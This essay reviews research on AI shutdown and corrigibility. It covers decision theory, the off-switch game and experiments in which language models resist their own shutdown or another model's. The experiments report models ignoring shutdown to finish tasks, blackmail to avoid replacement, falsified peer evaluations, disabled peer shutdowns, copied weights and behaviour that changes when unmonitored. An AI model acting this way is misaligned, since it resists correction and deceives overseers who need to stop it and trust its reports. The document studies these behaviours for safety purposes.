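Thornley shows that the difficulty extends beyond the scoring formula. He wants an agent that shuts down when someone presses the button, does not try to prevent or cause a press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. These requirements are narrower than corrigibility, which also requires the agent to repair the button.

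His first theorem concerns an agent that can leave the shutdown button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. Each choice changes only the probability of a press. The agent will try to prevent a press if it prefers the outcome of staying on, and try to cause one if it prefers the outcome of being shut down.

The theorem assumes that the agent thinks at least one step ahead and prefers a higher chance of the outcomes it prefers. If it ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, it must rank A at least as high as C. Adding a third option must not change how it ranks the other two, and shifting probability between outcomes it values equally must make no difference to it. Finally, it must care only about the results of tampering with the button, not about the tampering itself.

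This result would not apply to an agent with no preference about being shut down. The second theorem shows how hard it is to build such an agent that is still useful. It adds an assumption called completeness, which means that for any two outcomes, the agent either prefers one or values both exactly equally.

Suppose an agent looks up facts and finds between none and five, in either a short run or a long one. To be useful, it should prefer more facts to fewer when the runs are equally long. If it values three facts in a short run and three in a long run equally, it must then prefer four in a long run to three in a short one. Each of the six short outcomes can therefore tie with at most one of the six long outcomes. Of the 36 possible pairs of a short and a long outcome, at most six are ties, so the agent has a preference about how long it runs in at least 30.

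The third theorem shows why the time and energy usually needed to tamper with a button are a poor deterrent. Suppose the agent prefers finding 5 facts today and 12 tomorrow to finding 6 today and 10 tomorrow. If it also prefers finding 6 and then 10 to finding 6 and then shutting down, it must prefer 5 and then 12 to 6 and then a shutdown. It is therefore willing to lose a fact today to avoid a shutdown tomorrow. An agent that valued carrying on and shutting down equally would accept losses to prevent a press in some cases and to cause one in others.

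The more patient an agent is, the more it will sacrifice in this way. Patience also makes agents useful, because an agent that always took the best immediate result could not complete a long project. Developers therefore have commercial reasons to train agents to be patient, as OpenAI did with the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

The theorems show that an agent that reliably leaves the shutdown button alone must violate at least one of their assumptions, not that every useful agent will resist shutdown. Thornley treats each assumption as a place to look for a solution.

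### Preferring only between runs of the same length

Thornley proposes designing agents with incomplete preferences. Someone may have no preference between a career in law and one in music, and still have none if law paid an extra $100 a year. If she had valued the two exactly equally, the extra $100 would have made her prefer law. Thornley's agent would have this kind of gap in its preferences between any two runs of different lengths. It would prefer four facts to three if both runs ended at the same time, but would have no preference between three facts in a short run and five in a long one. Thornley calls this POST, short for preferences only between same-length trajectories.

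Such an agent would do as well as it could for each possible length, without trying to change the length. If tampering with the button took effort, an agent that tampered would do slightly worse at every length and gain nothing it preferred, so the agent should leave the button alone. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon also argue for incomplete preferences in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025).

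In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) describes how Cullen, Thornley and others trained agents to behave this way in simple games. The agent moves around a grid collecting coins, and it can step on a button that postpones the end of the game. Training rewards it for varying the length of its games and for collecting as many coins as possible within each length. The researchers score how evenly it varies the length. With two possible lengths, the score is 1 if the agent picks each half the time and 0 if it always picks the same one. The trained agents came close to the best possible results for both evenness and coin collection.

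Thorstad objects that these agents give up too much. Suppose the short game offers one coin and the long game 100. An ordinary agent learns to press the button for the long game and collects 100. A POST agent presses it half the time and averages 50.5. Both get the top score on the researchers' measure of usefulness, because each collects as many coins as possible in the time it has. If there were ten possible lengths and only the longest offered many coins, the POST agent would average little more than a tenth of what it could have collected. Thorstad compares it to a man who reasons that he will be better off not paying his taxes whether or not he goes to jail, and forgets that paying affects whether he goes. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense.

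How much this matters depends on the agent's job. The payment agent would lose little because it finishes at five o'clock whatever it does, but an agent looking after a satellite would lose a great deal because its job is to keep the satellite working for longer.

The game also shows that indifference to length does not guarantee obedience, since the POST agent postpones the end in half of its games, where doing so has no downside for it. The proposal relies on tampering having some downside for the agent, which is likely in practice but not certain. A POST agent would also have no reason to spend effort on keeping its button working, a weakness the proposal seems to share with utility indifference.

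### Whether resistance would lead to catastrophe

Thorstad also questions why anyone should accept such a trade-off. He is challenging the claim that AI could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's future prospects. A common reply to that claim is that people could switch the AI off, and the arguments above are meant to rebut this reply. He argues that to do so, they must show that it would be difficult to build a competent agent that accepts shutdown when people request it and carrying on would cause a catastrophe. He does not expect sceptics to dispute that some agents resist shutdown in some situations, but he argues that this is not enough.

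Omohundro's argument shows that staying on helps an agent achieve a given goal, but not that the agent will resist shutdown. An agent may have many goals, including respect for what people want, and some of these may favour shutting down. A catastrophe would also defeat most goals. For example, a payment agent would have no suppliers left to pay. But this gives the agent a reason to accept shutdown only if it sees the catastrophe coming. If it thought its operators were mistaken about the danger, it would see shutdown only as an interruption to its work.

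Thorstad replies to Thornley that an agent that prefers to keep running may prefer to stop once somebody has asked it to. He compares this to his dog, who would rather eat something disgusting than not, but prefers to drop it when Thorstad tells him to. An urgent request is evidence that something is badly wrong, so an agent unsure of what people want may defer to it. An agent that respects people's wishes will also care whether it has defied them, which violates Thornley's assumption that the agent is indifferent to tampering.

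Thornley considered training agents to dislike tampering. He doubted that anyone could be confident the dislike was general and strong enough to hold in all likely circumstances, because developers cannot yet reliably predict or explain what their systems do. Thorstad replies that developers would need to train this specific dislike only if their agents were otherwise inclined to cause catastrophes and ignore requests to stop. An agent can fall well short of always doing what people want and still respond to an emphatic warning.

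*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) gives a different theorem, about agents in situations unlike their training. It assumes that all goals that fit the training equally well are equally likely. If a goal favours shutting down in a new situation, swapping the value of shutdown with the value of a state the agent can keep returning to produces a goal that favours carrying on. Each such state gives a different goal, so with nine of them, the chance that the agent favours shutdown is at most about one in ten.

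Thorstad rejects the assumption of equal likelihood. Someone who has learned not to steal will not take an unattended albino snake just because she has never seen one before, and AI systems also apply general lessons to new situations, though he accepts that they do so imperfectly. The theorem is therefore weak evidence about an agent whose training included many requests to stop.

He also finds the experiments on language models insufficient, because they cover few tasks and the leading study involved no significant harm.

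Thorstad makes a good case that nobody has yet shown shutdown to be difficult in the circumstances that matter most for extinction. He does not show that it is easy, and he calls for more work on the missing assumptions. But most operators also need shutdown to prevent much smaller harms. The payment agent could ruin its company by resisting shutdown for an afternoon, and OpenAI's agents broke into another company without threatening humanity's survival. People also have to notice a danger before they can give an emphatic warning about it, and in July OpenAI took more than a week to notice.

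### Obeying the wrong order

If a system obeyed every request to shut down, anyone able to make a request could stop it. An attacker could disable a hospital's software just by asking. To prevent this, Orseau and Armstrong let the designers specify who may interrupt the agent, for instance by requiring a digitally signed message. An ordinary program can check the signature, so the agent does not have to judge who is asking. However, the check would also accept a message signed with a stolen key, or a mistaken request from the key's owner.

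Even a sensible shutdown order can be hard to carry out well. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that is constructing a building when someone presses its shutdown button. It might endanger people nearby if it immediately stopped controlling its heavy machinery, but if it first took down everything it had started to build, part of the agent would have to keep running for hours or days.

An agent could instead obey only the orders it considers justified. This would block some bad orders, but the agent would be most likely to misjudge an order when the agent itself was at fault. If the payment agent believed the false invoices were genuine, it would think the finance director's order to stop was a mistake.

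As a compromise, the agent could object and then comply, as Anthropic did with the government's order in June. For example, it could report what a stop would interrupt, wait 30 seconds, and then stop unless someone had cancelled the order. At Knight Capital's average rate of loss, a 30-second delay would have cost about $5 million.

People can also make the opposite mistake and fail to order a stop because they do not know that anything is wrong. Carey and Everitt's *Human Control* (2023) addresses this case with a standard called shutdown instructability, which requires the system, among other things, to ensure that people order a shutdown whenever they should expect carrying on to do more harm than good. This conflicts with Thornley's rule that an agent must not try to get the button pressed, unless the rule makes an exception for honest warnings. Thorstad drops the rule from his version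 of the problem because he sees nothing wrong with an agent encouraging people to shut it down when its actions would lead to catastrophe.

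## The off-switch game: when a system has reason to defer

An agent that is unsure what people want has a reason to accept a shutdown, because an order to stop is evidence of what they want. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) turned this idea into a small mathematical model. The robot in the model tries to do what is best for a person but does not know exactly what that is. Its "beliefs" are the probabilities it uses to choose an action.

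### Act, switch off or wait

The robot has one action to consider, and it moves first, with three options. It can act at once without giving the person a say, for example by disabling its off switch. It can switch itself off. Or it can announce the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off. The action is worth *U* to the person, who knows this value but cannot write it down for the robot. If the robot is off, the value is 0.

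Suppose the payment agent finds an unusual invoice. Paying it is worth +10 to the company if the invoice is genuine and −20 if it is false. The agent estimates an 80% chance that it is genuine, while the finance director knows for certain whether it is. Paying at once has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. Waiting for the director has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 = 8, because she allows a genuine payment and stops a false one.

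In general, acting at once is worth E[*U*], the average of the possible values. Waiting for a person who never makes mistakes is worth E[max(*U*, 0)], the average after replacing every negative value with zero. Whatever *U* turns out to be, max(*U*, 0) is at least as large as *U* and at least as large as 0. It follows that

E[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*U*], 0).

Waiting is therefore never worse than acting or switching off. It is better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. This holds even if the robot is almost certain the action is good, though it then gains very little by waiting.

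The argument works only because the person's decision depends on *U*. If lightning switched the payment agent off half the time, regardless of the invoice, waiting would be worth only 2 and the agent should pay at once. The robot accepts a shutdown because the order is evidence that carrying on would do harm. Under utility indifference, it would instead be compensated for being switched off.

### When the person makes mistakes

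Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to nursery. The car should not offer the toddler an off switch, because she could not tell whether it was driving badly. Adults make mistakes too, so the robot has to compare its own uncertainty with the chance that the person will decide wrongly.

If the finance director decides wrongly with probability *e*, she allows a genuine payment with probability 1 − *e* and a false one with probability *e*. Waiting is then worth

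0.8 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.2 × 20 × *e* = 8 − 12*e*.

Paying at once is still worth 4, so the agent waits only if *e* is below one third. If the agent is instead 99% sure that the invoice is genuine, paying at once is worth 9.7 and waiting is worth 9.9 − 10.1*e*, so it waits only if *e* is below about 2%. An agent that has watched the finance director approve similar invoices for a year may become this confident. It would then have a reason to bypass her even if she were right 97% of the time.

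Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, derive an exact limit for a robot whose beliefs follow a bell curve with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*. They assume that the person rarely makes a mistake when a lot is at stake, and describe her unreliability by a number *β*. With *β* = 5, for example, she wrongly stops an action worth +5 about 27% of the time, but wrongly allows one worth −20 only about 2% of the time. The robot waits if

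|*μ*| ≤ *σ*² / 2*β*.

If *σ* is 10 and *β* is 5, the robot waits if it expects the action to be worth between −10 and +10. Halving its uncertainty, *σ*, to 5 shrinks this range to between −2.5 and +2.5. The robot acts without asking if the expected value is above the range, and switches itself off if the value is below it.

Real mistakes may follow neither pattern. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) allow any beliefs and any pattern of error. They show that the best choice depends on only five numbers: the chance that the action is good, its average value when it is good and when it is bad, and how often the person decides correctly in each case.

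If the finance director wrongly stops a fraction *f* of genuine payments and wrongly allows a fraction *m* of false ones, waiting is worth 8 − 8*f* − 4*m*. If she allows everything, waiting is worth 4, the same as paying at once, so the agent has no reason to wait. If she catches every false invoice but also stops more than half of the genuine ones, waiting is worth less than 4, so her excessive caution gives the agent a reason to pay without asking her.

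OpenAI's 30-minute rule makes a pause the default, and the company deliberately accepts that some stops will be mistaken. This is sensible for the company, but an agent that reasoned like the robot in the game would have less reason to defer to overseers who follow such a rule.

### Haste and poor information

Waiting also takes time. If the delay lowers the value of waiting by *c*, waiting is worth 8 − 12*e* − *c*, and the payment agent waits only if 12*e* + *c* is less than 4. The table gives invented values for four situations, and paying at once is worth 4 in all of them.

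| Situation | Error rate | Cost of delay | Value of waiting | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 5% | 0.1 | 7.3 | Wait |
| Urgent, good information | 5% | 1 | 6.4 | Wait |
| Not urgent, poor information | 30% | 0.1 | 4.3 | Wait |
| Urgent, poor information | 30% | 1 | 3.4 | Act |

Haste and poor information change the agent's choice here only when combined, as they usually are in a crisis. Operators have less time to examine each question, the fault may have disabled their monitoring, and each minute of delay does more harm. Wängberg and colleagues give the example of share trading that happens in milliseconds, too fast for people to process the data. An agent that deferred in every calm test could therefore stop deferring in an emergency without any change in its goals.

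The agent also has to estimate *e* and *c* itself. If it overestimates how often people make mistakes, it may bypass someone whose judgement is better than its own.

Designers might try to prevent this by making the robot less sure of itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that the robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence. Extra uncertainty gives it a stronger reason to wait but makes it less useful, especially when it has more actions to choose from. A payment agent that doubted every invoice would leave the finance director to do most of the work.

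Too many questions can also overwhelm the people who answer them, as happened to Waymo's remote operators during the San Francisco blackout. *The Oversight Game* (2025) studies how to use human oversight when people have limited capacity for it.

### A robot that is wrong about what people want

Uncertainty helps only if it covers the thing the robot is wrong about. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows this with a game in which a robot can choose a safe action worth 1 or a risky one. The risky action is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, and only the person knows which. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the general framework behind the off-switch game, in which a robot learns what a person values.)

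In a tenth of games, a programming error reverses a sign, so the robot values the bad outcome at +54 instead of −50. The faulty robot is still unsure which outcome it faces, and its probabilities are correct. But it values both outcomes above the safe action, so nothing the person says can change its choice. As a result, she loses 50 in 5% of all games, an average loss of 2.5 per game. Since she can never gain more than 2 in any game, she loses on average however well she gives her orders. Adding a shutdown instruction does not help, because the faulty robot has no reason to follow it.

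Carey then considers a robot with a built-in rule to shut down whenever the person tells it to. If the person gives sensible orders, she now gains 1 when the robot works properly and 0 when it is faulty, for an average of 0.9. But if the faulty robot can avoid the situation in which the rule applies, it does so, and she again loses on average.

A trial period would not catch every error of this kind. Carey imagines a robot that cannot tell a good action from a bad one and records both under the same name. It predicts the person's choices perfectly while watching her, then takes the bad action every time.

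His remedy is a small shutdown module, simple enough for people to verify rigorously, that can override the rest of the system even if the rest contains serious mistakes. The system should also have some incentive to keep the module and none to remove or damage it. OpenAI's Control Room can override a model in this way, but it gives agents no reason to leave the control alone.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness. In their game, the robot can learn about *U* only from the person's decision. If it had another source of information, it might disable the switch, learn what it needed and then decide for itself. This would do little harm if the robot had learned correctly, but a robot that was very confident in something false would be more dangerous and less likely to let a person switch it off.

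### When each side knows something different

In the original game the person knows everything relevant that the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption. In their main example, an AI assistant has a program that will delete some files. The person knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the program is an old or a new type. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the program has these values:

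| | Old program | New program |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person has to decide without knowing whether the program is old or new. On version 1.0 she says no, because a crash would lose more than a success would gain. On version 2.0 she says yes. The average payoff is 1. If the assistant instead runs old programs immediately and asks only about new ones, it gains the +3 she would have refused on version 1.0, which raises the average to 7/4. The best assistant therefore acts without asking half the time, even though the person is perfectly rational and they share the same goal.

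The assistant could try to fix this by telling her which type of program it has. Garber and colleagues prove that if the assistant can communicate everything it observes, always deferring is as good as any other policy. Partial communication is less reliable, and in some games, letting the assistant send one more kind of message changes it from always deferring to hardly ever deferring.

Giving the person better information can also make the assistant defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant always asks when the person can see only the first digit of the version number. When she can see the whole number, the best assistant stops asking about one of the two types of program. The average result rises from 1 to 4/3, because they can now avoid the worst combination and run the program in every other case. Giving the assistant less information can have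 the same effect.

These results concern a single decision by a rational person who can be asked without any downside. Garber and colleagues leave open how often such examples arise in practice. The model is also set up so that the assistant's disobedience benefits the person, since both maximise the same score. Disobedience becomes a problem when that score leaves out something she cares about. Still, an operator cannot assume that a better monitoring screen will make an agent more willing to wait.

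### Rewarding deference directly

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) describes an agent that defers without relying on uncertainty. The agent has five separate scores, in descending order of importance: waiting for permission, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing its task. Their weights are far enough apart that success at the task cannot make up for failing to wait.

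Suppose the payment agent earns 100 points for waiting and loses 100 for acting without permission, while no payment can gain or lose the company more than 20. If the finance director is wrong half the time, waiting is worth 2 to the company and acting is worth 4. The original robot would act, but Nayebi's agent waits because acting would gain 2 points and lose 200.

For a single decision, Nayebi proves that every optimal agent of this kind waits, leaves the switch working and tells the truth. The proof holds however the two sides share information and however often the person makes mistakes. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* similarly treats the shutdown command as an emergency stop whose value does not depend on the task.

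An agent that always waits can still do harm if the person gives the wrong answer. To prove that people benefit on average, Nayebi assumes that the overseer stops the agent whenever the available information suggests the action would do more harm than stopping. He also assumes that having the agent off is not harmful on average. A tired operator may not stop the agent when they should, and turning off a system that runs a country's water supply may be harmful on average.

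Nayebi extends his guarantee to agents that take many steps, create sub-agents and learn the five scores imperfectly, but only under a very demanding condition. The agent must value a reward one step later at less than 1/9 of the same reward now. Call this fraction *γ*. The result requires the safety margin on the fourth score to exceed 2*γ*/(1 − *γ*) times the highest total score possible in one step. That margin is at most the fourth weight, and the highest total is more than four times the fourth weight, because the first three weights are each larger. So *γ*/(1 − *γ*) must be below 1/8, and *γ* below 1/9.

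An agent this impatient could hardly complete a long project. The theorem's upper limit on the chance of a violation also grows very quickly with the number of steps. After ten steps it contains a factor of more than 400 million, so it guarantees something only if the agent has learned its scores almost perfectly. The true chance may be far lower, but the theorem does not show this. The proof for a single decision does not have this problem.

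The proofs also assume that nobody has changed the agent's scores. Nayebi shows that no procedure can determine, for every agent an attacker might have altered, whether it will ever violate the rules. It is feasible, however, to check what an agent would do over a fixed number of steps.

### What the game leaves out

The off-switch game has one person whose interests define what is good. Suppose the finance director orders an agent to stop a payment that the head of purchasing wants to go through. The agent can learn from the order what the director wants, but not which of the two it should serve. Somebody has to decide that before the agent can calculate whether to defer. Anthropic and the Pentagon could not agree on who should set the limits on Claude's use, and a better estimate of what either side wanted would not have resolved the dispute.

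In the game, the robot also knows that the answer comes from the right person. Suppose instead that the payment agent thinks an attacker forges some of the answers, always choosing the wrong one, and that the finance director never makes a mistake. The chance of a forgery then has the same effect as her error rate, so if it is above one third, the agent stops waiting for an answer. An attacker could make the agent ignore genuine orders by sending enough false ones. Digital signatures reduce this risk by making forgeries rare.

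The original game lasts one round, so a robot that accepts a shutdown does not lose any future work. If the payment agent had 100 invoices to process and the first was doubtful, a shutdown over that invoice would also prevent the other 99, so the agent might skip it to keep running. The finance director could avoid part of this conflict if she could reject one payment without switching the agent off, but in an emergency she may need to stop everything.

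Several agents can fail to defer even if each would defer alone. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) extended the game to more than one agent. Agrawal and colleagues later proved that if each of two agents would defer alone, the pair will also defer, provided the value of their actions together is the sum of the separate values. Otherwise, deference can break down. Suppose two agents are each unsure whether their own repair to a computer system would help, but confident that both repairs together would. If each expects the other to go ahead, it has little uncertainty left for a person to resolve, so waiting for a person who sometimes makes mistakes is no longer worthwhile. The game also does not model agents that deceive or coerce the person.

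The largest gap is between the robot in the game and commercial AI systems. The robot's designers give it probabilities for what a person wants and make it treat her decisions as evidence. Developers train language models to predict text and then reward them for certain kinds of answer. This may produce behaviour that looks like deference, but it does not guarantee that the model represents its uncertainty about people's wishes or treats an order to stop as evidence of what they want. Nayebi adds that common training methods combine obedience, honesty and usefulness into a single learned score, so a large enough gain in usefulness could outweigh obedience.

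Training might make a model defer even if it does not reason like the game's robot. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano's argument that rewarding deference and penalising attempts to avoid shutdown could plausibly make corrigibility stable. A model trained this way might keep deferring when the game's robot would not, for instance when its operators were hurried and badly informed. But a theorem about the robot cannot show whether the training has worked, so researchers have to test the models themselves.

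## Experiments on whether language models accept shutdown

In 2025 Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, published the best-known test of whether language models accept shutdown. A model solves a series of maths problems until a message warns it that its computer is about to shut down. The theory of corrigibility predicts that a capable agent may resist at this point, because it can't finish its task once the computer is off. Several models did resist, and researchers have since disagreed about why.

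### Palisade's maths test

Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade gave the problems to thirteen leading models. The models had to request each new problem. Partway through, they learned that their next request would start a program that shut the computer down. A model that accepted this made the request and left its work unfinished. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it answered further problems anyway.

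Thorstad reports that the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs when they were not told to allow it. News Ghana's *Advanced AI Systems Display Self Preservation Tendencies* gives a lower figure for o3, 79 of 100 runs, probably from an earlier and smaller round of tests.

The researchers then told the models to allow a shutdown if one came. Resistance fell to 2% for o3 and to zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. They tried several other versions of the instruction on Grok 4, and the results varied widely.

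| Instruction to Grok 4 | Runs in which it resisted |
|---|---|
| Nothing about allowing a shutdown | 93% |
| Allow a shutdown, in the user's message | 72% |
| Allow a shutdown, in the system prompt | 97% |
| Allow it even if this interferes with the task | 67% |
| Allow it, with priority over any other instruction | 2% |

Grok 4 was least likely to obey a shutdown rule when the rule was in the system prompt, which contains the standing instructions that a company gives a model before any user writes to it. A company would naturally put its shutdown rule there, because models are supposed to give these instructions more weight than a user's message.

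Thorstad points out that when models were instructed to allow shutdown, most of the remaining resistance came from Grok 4. He thinks the results for the other twelve models are mostly evidence against widespread resistance. That is a fair reading for models given a clear instruction, but without one, o3 and GPT-5 resisted about nine times in ten, and an operator may not have thought to give one.

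### Survival or an unfinished task

The results have two main explanations. The models may have a general tendency to keep themselves running, or they may have received conflicting instructions and prioritized finishing the task. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* argues for the second explanation. The researchers rebuilt the test and ran each version 1,000 times on the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They used a stricter measure than Palisade's, under which the model failed if it did anything except immediately make the request that would shut it down, even if it only tried to hand in its answers early or save its work.

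By this measure, Gemini complied in 7% of runs in the original test. When the user's first message said that a shutdown might come and that the model must allow it, compliance rose to 84%. It reached 100% when the message also said that this rule took priority over all others and explained how to comply. The explanation was necessary because the model had sometimes done nothing, apparently treating inaction as the way to accept a shutdown.

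The researchers next told Gemini that it would be wiped and replaced by a newer model, and it still complied every time. Under the clarified instructions, o3 and OpenAI's smaller o4-mini also complied in every run. When the order to shut down came only after the maths task was finished, all three models always complied, even under the original instructions.

If a test finds no failures in *n* independent runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, by a common statistical rule. For 1,000 runs that is 0.3%, so a company that stopped 10,000 agents in the same situation might see up to 30 failures. Google DeepMind's researchers accept that resistance could reappear with more runs or in a modified test.

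Palisade had also tried clearer instructions, which reduced resistance but did not eliminate it in every model. Google DeepMind tested Palisade's wording in its own version of the experiment and found it less effective than the wording Google DeepMind had used. BlueDot's *Shutdown resistance revisited*, a one-week student project, put Google DeepMind's wording into Palisade's test. The model o4-mini resisted shutdown in about 15% of 100 runs with Palisade's instruction to allow it, and in none of another 100 runs with Google DeepMind's wording. The project tested only one model, but its results suggest that much of the two teams' disagreement came from how they phrased the instructions.

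Palisade's researchers agree that the models resisted largely to finish the task, and say they never claimed otherwise. They give less weight to the finding that the right wording removes the behaviour, because trying enough prompts can probably remove almost any behaviour.

What this means for later systems is still disputed. In the discussion below Google DeepMind's article, one commenter argued that preventing a shutdown to finish a task is what the theory predicts. On this view, the results with a clear instruction show only that today's models give more weight to instructions than to that reasoning, and developers cannot write an instruction against every harmful shortcut. A reply distinguished between a model that avoids one shutdown because it would block a task and a model that has learned in training a general tendency to keep itself running. The maths test is evidence only of the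 first kind.

Further tests could separate these explanations. A model with a general tendency to stay on should resist even when it has no task left, and should resist more when the shutdown is permanent. Google DeepMind found neither in the three models it tested. Researchers could also tell a model that another copy will finish its work. If it resists only to finish the task, it should then stop resisting. They could also block the task with a broken tool instead of a shutdown, and see whether the model works around it just as persistently. Each test environment needs careful design. *How to design environments for understanding model motives* warns that conflicting directives and unintended nudges can produce behaviour that looks interesting but reveals little about a model's motives.

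In one experiment, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 acted as an assistant at a fictional company and read emails implying that it would soon be replaced and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. News Ghana reports that it threatened to expose him in about 84% of runs. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) describes later Google DeepMind research, which found that such behaviour came largely from prompts stressing how important the model's goal was. The behaviour almost disappeared without that language, which companies hardly ever use in their own prompts.

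Developers have also trained models against this behaviour. According to *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic has reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests, including in its system cards, which describe how a developer tested a model. But a good score on a well-known test is weaker evidence of how a model will behave in situations that nobody has tested.

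### Why the cause matters less in an emergency

If the invented company's payment agent keeps paying false invoices after the finance director tells it to stop, the company loses the same money whether the agent is protecting itself or trying to clear the day's invoices. She doesn't have time to find out which, so she needs a way to stop the agent without its cooperation, such as ending its process and revoking its access to the bank.

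The models in Palisade's test could interfere because they had access to the shutdown program and had to start it themselves. OpenAI's Control Room does not depend on the model in this way. Palisade's rates therefore measure how often a model cooperates with a shutdown, which is only one factor in how often a shutdown would work.

The cause of the resistance matters more before an emergency than during one, because if the cause is ambiguity, clearer instructions can easily fix it. An order written in a crisis is likely to be short and to conflict with the agent's task. In this respect, the original test, which found high rates of resistance, is closer to an emergency than the version with carefully worded instructions. A company can prepare by telling the agent that an order to stop overrides unfinished work, and exactly what to do when it receives one.

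The cause matters much more for predicting how future systems will behave. If ambiguous instructions are the whole explanation, resistance should decline as developers write better instructions and train models to follow them. But the commenter on Google DeepMind's article expects training on long tasks to strengthen models' reasoning that a shutdown is an obstacle. OpenAI's agents in the Hugging Face incident had such training but are not known to have resisted shutdown. A model's capability does not by itself show whether it will resist, since GPT-5 and Grok 4 were both among the most capable models in Palisade's test and responded very differently to the same instruction.

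### Protecting other models

In experiments from 2026, models interfered with the shutdown of other models, which is hard to explain by an unfinished task. Researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz call this behavior peer preservation. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* found it in all eight models it tested, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5.

Each model worked as an agent at a fictional company. Its stored memory described earlier games with a second agent, the peer, and gave the peer a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10. The model then received an ordinary office task, with no instruction to protect the peer. In one scenario, it had to mark the peer's answers. Company policy was to shut down any agent that scored below a threshold, and the peer's true score was below it. In another scenario, the model had to clear a server that held the peer's weights.

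The researchers measured how often the models misreported the peer's results, disabled its shutdown, copied its weights elsewhere, or behaved differently when told that nobody was monitoring them. Kahn reports that Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of a trusted peer in 99.7% of runs, and that Gemini 3 Pro copied a peer's weights in up to 97%. These rates are among the highest in the study. The models also protected peers with low trust scores, though less often.

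Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly refused the task and called the shutdown unethical. Refusal also leaves the peer running, but the operator learns of it immediately and can give the job to somebody else. A falsified report would leave the operator believing the peer had passed.

In this experiment, a model that only pursued its assigned task would have caused the shutdown. Dawn Song, who led the research, told Kahn that the prompts did not stress the importance of the goal and that her team does not know why the models behave this way. They may be playing a role, repeating patterns from their training data, applying an overly broad idea of harm, or acting on a real preference for preserving other models.

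The experiments don't rule out other explanations. A model might save the weights because they look valuable, as a careful employee might hesitate to delete the only copy of a large file. A follow-up, *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models*, includes a comparison in which the server holds a customer database instead of weights. It also varies the peer's model family, uses the names of real AI companies and adds explicit instructions to comply.

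Another of its comparisons removes a passage at the end of the standard prompt instructing the model to keep working and stating that it could not ask for clarification. Removing this passage may matter a good deal, because a model that can consult a person has more honest ways to object to a shutdown and so might interfere less.

The presence of a peer can also make a model more likely to prevent its own shutdown. Gemini 3 Pro's rate rose from 1% to 31%. *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* found larger increases in a controlled experiment with four models, from 1% to 43% for GPT-4o and from 2% to 83% for Gemini 3 Flash. Not all four behaved this way, and their behavior ranged from covert interference to open refusal and full compliance. A company that tests its agents one at a time could therefore miss resistance that appears only when they work together.

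Researchers at the universities of Stuttgart and Oxford studied larger groups of agents. According to Actualno's *ИИ иска право на самозащита*, a Bulgarian news report, agents tried to prevent another agent's shutdown in 38.3% of cases, and did so more often when the group was larger or the shutdown seemed more final. Zuerst!'s *KI-Agenten sabotieren ihre Abschaltung* (2026), an article in a partisan German magazine, reports that the researchers were not testing whether agents resisted in order to complete a task. If that is right, the study is further evidence that an unfinished task isn't the only reason agents resist shutdown. But the overall rate depends on the group sizes and types of shutdown the researchers chose, so it does not predict how often agents would interfere in a particular company.

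One agent described the shutdown as attempted murder because the other agent would lose data tied to its identity and memory. The researchers stress that such statements do not mean the agents are conscious. Models learn from human writing, which contains many arguments against killing, and can produce these arguments without experiencing anything.

These results point to a risk for companies that use AI to supervise AI, as OpenAI does in its monitoring. If a supervising model hid a fault to protect the model it was watching, the people who decide on a shutdown would not learn of the fault. A company could reduce this risk by checking a sample of the supervisor's reports by hand, or by not telling the supervisor that a low score leads to shutdown.

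### Tests that models may recognise

A model that recognises a test may behave differently from how it would in real use, so the test can overstate or understate its willingness to be shut down. It may comply because it expects the researchers to judge it, or resist because it treats the shutdown warning as part of a puzzle it is supposed to solve. Google DeepMind found signs of the second in Gemini 2.5 Pro's written reasoning. In the original maths test, the reasoning raised the possibility that the warning was part of the challenge in 33% of the runs where the model failed to comply. With an advance instruction to allow the shutdown, the model failed far less often, but its reasoning raised this possibility in 89% of those failures. Some of the apparent resistance may therefore be an attempt to do what the model thought the testers wanted.

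In the peer-preservation study, some models graded their peers more honestly when they believed that the company was monitoring them. A model that suspects it is being tested may likewise behave better than it would in real use, so experiments may also understate how often models resist shutdown.

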